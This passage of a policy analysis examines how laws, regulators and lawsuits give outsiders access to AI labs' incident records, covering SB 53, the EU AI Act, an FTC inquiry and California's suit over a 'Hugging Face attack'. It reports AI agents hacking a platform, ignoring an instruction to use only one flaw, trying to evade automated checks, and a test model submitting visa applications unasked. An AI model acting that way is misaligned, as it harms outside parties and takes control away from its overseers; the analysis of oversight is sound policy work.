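New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Neither law gives independent auditors access to labs, though legislators have proposed bills to give them a larger role. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Certifiers competing for customers might be tempted to be lenient. AB 1405 addressed conflicts of interest more directly by proposing a state register of AI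 auditors, a way to report misconduct, and limits on auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Illinois lawmakers have also considered independent audits in SB 315.

An audit law can achieve little if the auditor only checks whether a lab followed its own framework. A lab that promises to review its monitoring once a year will pass more easily than one that promises weekly reviews.

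The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and six technology executives on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. It could still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat it as deception if a company falsely told customers that it had an outside auditor.

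### Incidents

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. Under the EU Code, a lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially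 increases catastrophic risk. No other incidents are covered.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it only if it fell into the category for deception. Agents tried to evade automated checks, but OpenAI would have had to judge whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't look up what OpenAI decided. From 2027 the state's emergency office will publish an annual summary without company names. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which covers some of what the EU Act may miss.

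After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, the federal government demanded that all AI companies report such incidents immediately and fix the cause. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The demand came from Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials he had just set up to coordinate AI policy. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the group's statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement.

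The force is planning a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, so a company that reports late may face little more than anger from officials in Washington. That could still matter to a lab that hopes to sell to the government.

### Data on how people use AI

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers a right to study misuse. Its data-access rule covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. A researcher at a university or similar body applies to a national regulator for the data needed to study a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content. If the company objects that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, it must suggest an alternative,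 and the regulator decides.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that a separate provision of the Act requires.

Researchers can use the Act to study ChatGPT only if the Commission designates it, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to do so. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, but size alone doesn't trigger the duties. If a designation covered only the search feature, researchers might still be unable to study conversations that didn't involve a web search, such as one in which someone asked for help with a scam.

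California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures could partly replace the estimates of users in distress that OpenAI published once, though companies may dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion chatbot.

### Which rules reach misuse by customers?

Most of these rules barely touch ordinary misuse:

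- SB 53 and the RAISE Act require labs to report harm to people or property from misuse only when it is catastrophic. They don't cover a typical scam, stalking case or break-in.
- The EU AI Act reaches misuse if it leads to a death, serious damage to health or property, or another harm on its list of serious incidents.
- The Digital Services Act could let researchers study patterns of misuse on a designated service, but not investigate a particular customer.
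- The White House Accord creates no enforceable duty to report misuse.
- An older US law does reach individual customers. Online providers must report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, and a large provider can face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure. The law doesn't require them to search for it.

SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooting even if it had happened in California, because the death toll of eight was far below the law's threshold. A similar attack in Europe might count as a serious incident under the EU Act, but the lab would report it only after the deaths. No rule in the table would have required OpenAI to warn police when it banned the account.

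These laws also give METR and other evaluators no right to read customers' conversations or check a sample of banned accounts. Outsiders who have obtained such records on a large scale, as the newspapers did from OpenAI, have needed a court order.

### The FTC's inquiry

After something goes wrong, a government can often use general laws to demand records that AI laws don't cover. The FTC enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. CBS News confirmed this with the agency (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

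*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials are relevant because the law prohibits companies from deceiving customers. An agent hacking a website doesn't by itself show deception, but an advertisement promising constant monitoring might, if nobody was watching the agent.

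On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of early November, it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

The FTC sets the questions and can ask a court to compel answers if a company refuses. The public may see very little of the material because the agency must keep most of it confidential. Outsiders might learn the details only if the agency sues or settles.

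Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC has included METR in its inquiry. METR holds private reports and interview notes that labs would not let it publish, so the FTC might obtain evidence from METR that the public versions leave out. But labs may tell evaluators less if they expect the information to reach a regulator. Even under a confidentiality agreement, an evaluator can't promise to withhold notes from an agency with a valid legal demand.

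FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he meant the Hugging Face attack, his claim is hard to reconcile with METR and Redwood's account, in which agents ignored an instruction to use only a specified flaw. His remark was not a finding of the inquiry, but it shows why it matters who interprets the records as well as who obtains them.

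### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit rests on two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. No court has ruled on these claims.

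OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, and NPR reports that the company has admitted failing to monitor them in ways its own researchers considered important. It is for the court to decide whether that failure broke the law and whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. In a statement, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes them more carefully as cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

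The figure of 80 means little without a definition of loss of control. An agent that opened one forbidden web page and a group of 700 agents that broke into a company might each count as one case. For the same reason, comparing the 80 with the 44 cases that METR recorded at four companies earlier in the year would be a mistake. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. It could support this claim by publishing a list of incidents with the date, affected systems and severity of each.

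The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. California says in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can brief officials several times and still withhold the documents they would need to check what it told them.

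OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. The fact that other labs share the problem is a good argument for a rule that covers all of them, but it is a weak defence if OpenAI broke the law.

If the case continues, both sides will have to exchange evidence in a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. But a judge can keep trade secrets out of public filings, and a settlement could end the case before most of the evidence comes out.

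California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and seeks an order requiring it to change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That order may matter most for preventing another incident.

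The California suit is mainly about what agents did in testing. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, alleging, among other things, that it coached people to hurt themselves or others. Those cases, and British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge, are more likely to bring customers' conversations before a court.

Congress may also demand information. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena powers from 3 January 2027. A committee could demand the full version of METR's November report on Anthropic and, unlike the FTC, has wide freedom to publish what it receives.

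### Air-accident investigators and bank examiners

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, and bank regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. The table compares these agencies' powers with those of the outsiders who have examined AI labs.

| | Who sets the scope | Who can demand records | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
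| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | Nobody; the investigators could only ask | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Air-accident investigators | The NTSB | The NTSB, by subpoena if necessary | The NTSB, which publishes its report |
| Resident bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator, as part of routine supervision | The regulator, which keeps most findings secret |
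| FTC and state attorneys general | The agency, within the laws it enforces | The agency, through subpoenas that a court can enforce | The agency and the courts, within confidentiality rules |

The NTSB also relies on companies for expertise. It invites the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline to take part in an investigation because they know the aircraft and how its crew used it. These companies work under the board's rules and can't publish what they learn without its permission. In 2024, Boeing gave journalists unreleased information about a panel that had blown out of one of its planes in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and said it would subpoena any records it needed. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR needed the company's permission to publish.

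Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) look for causes and recommend changes, but don't punish anyone. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and staff to be frank. OpenAI has no such protection when it reports its incidents to California.

Bank examiners can question staff without waiting for an accident, and can return the next week to see whether the bank has fixed a problem. Most of what they tell the bank is confidential, so even the bank can't publish it. METR's access at Anthropic is similar in some ways, but it is voluntary, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

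Accident boards and resident examiners would suit different problems at AI labs. An accident board could have ordered OpenAI to search its training data for the origins of July's attack, or to rerun the research model under controlled conditions. Resident examiners would be better able to notice that a biological filter had been off for months, or to check a random sample of misuse cases. Both could press awkward questions without worrying about whether the lab would invite them back.

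### Objections to stronger powers

Secrets that labs share with a government could be stolen from it. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, disclosed that hackers had read officials' emails for more than a year, including some with sensitive information about banks' finances. Some banks reportedly cut back on what they sent the agency electronically. Labs have even more reason to worry about model weights, which a thief could use immediately. But the risk comes mainly from copying material to government computers, and officials could instead examine it on the lab's own machines, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

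Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and labs can pay them far more than a government can. An official who doesn't know which records exist may ask for the wrong ones. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission appoint outside experts, who would bring skills like METR's to an investigation with legal force. There are still few of these experts, and many have worked with the labs or hope to.

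Large labs can afford to pay for outside examiners, and the thresholds in SB 53 already exempt small companies. Banks pay fees that fund much of their own supervision. A similar levy on AI companies would cover the cost of examinations without letting each lab choose and pay its own examiner, which is the weakness of Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture.

Examiners who spend years inside a company may come to share its view of the risks, a problem known as regulatory capture. Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems. Rotating examiners between labs and publishing a list of overdue warnings would help.

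Officials can also be too close to the government's aims. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that the NTSB could criticise the department freely. Ferguson, by contrast, runs the FTC's inquiry into AI companies while helping to lead the Super Intelligence Force, under a president who opposes slowing AI down. A government could also use its powers to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. An investigator would be harder to misuse in either way if ministers couldn't easily dismiss it and it had to publish its reasons.
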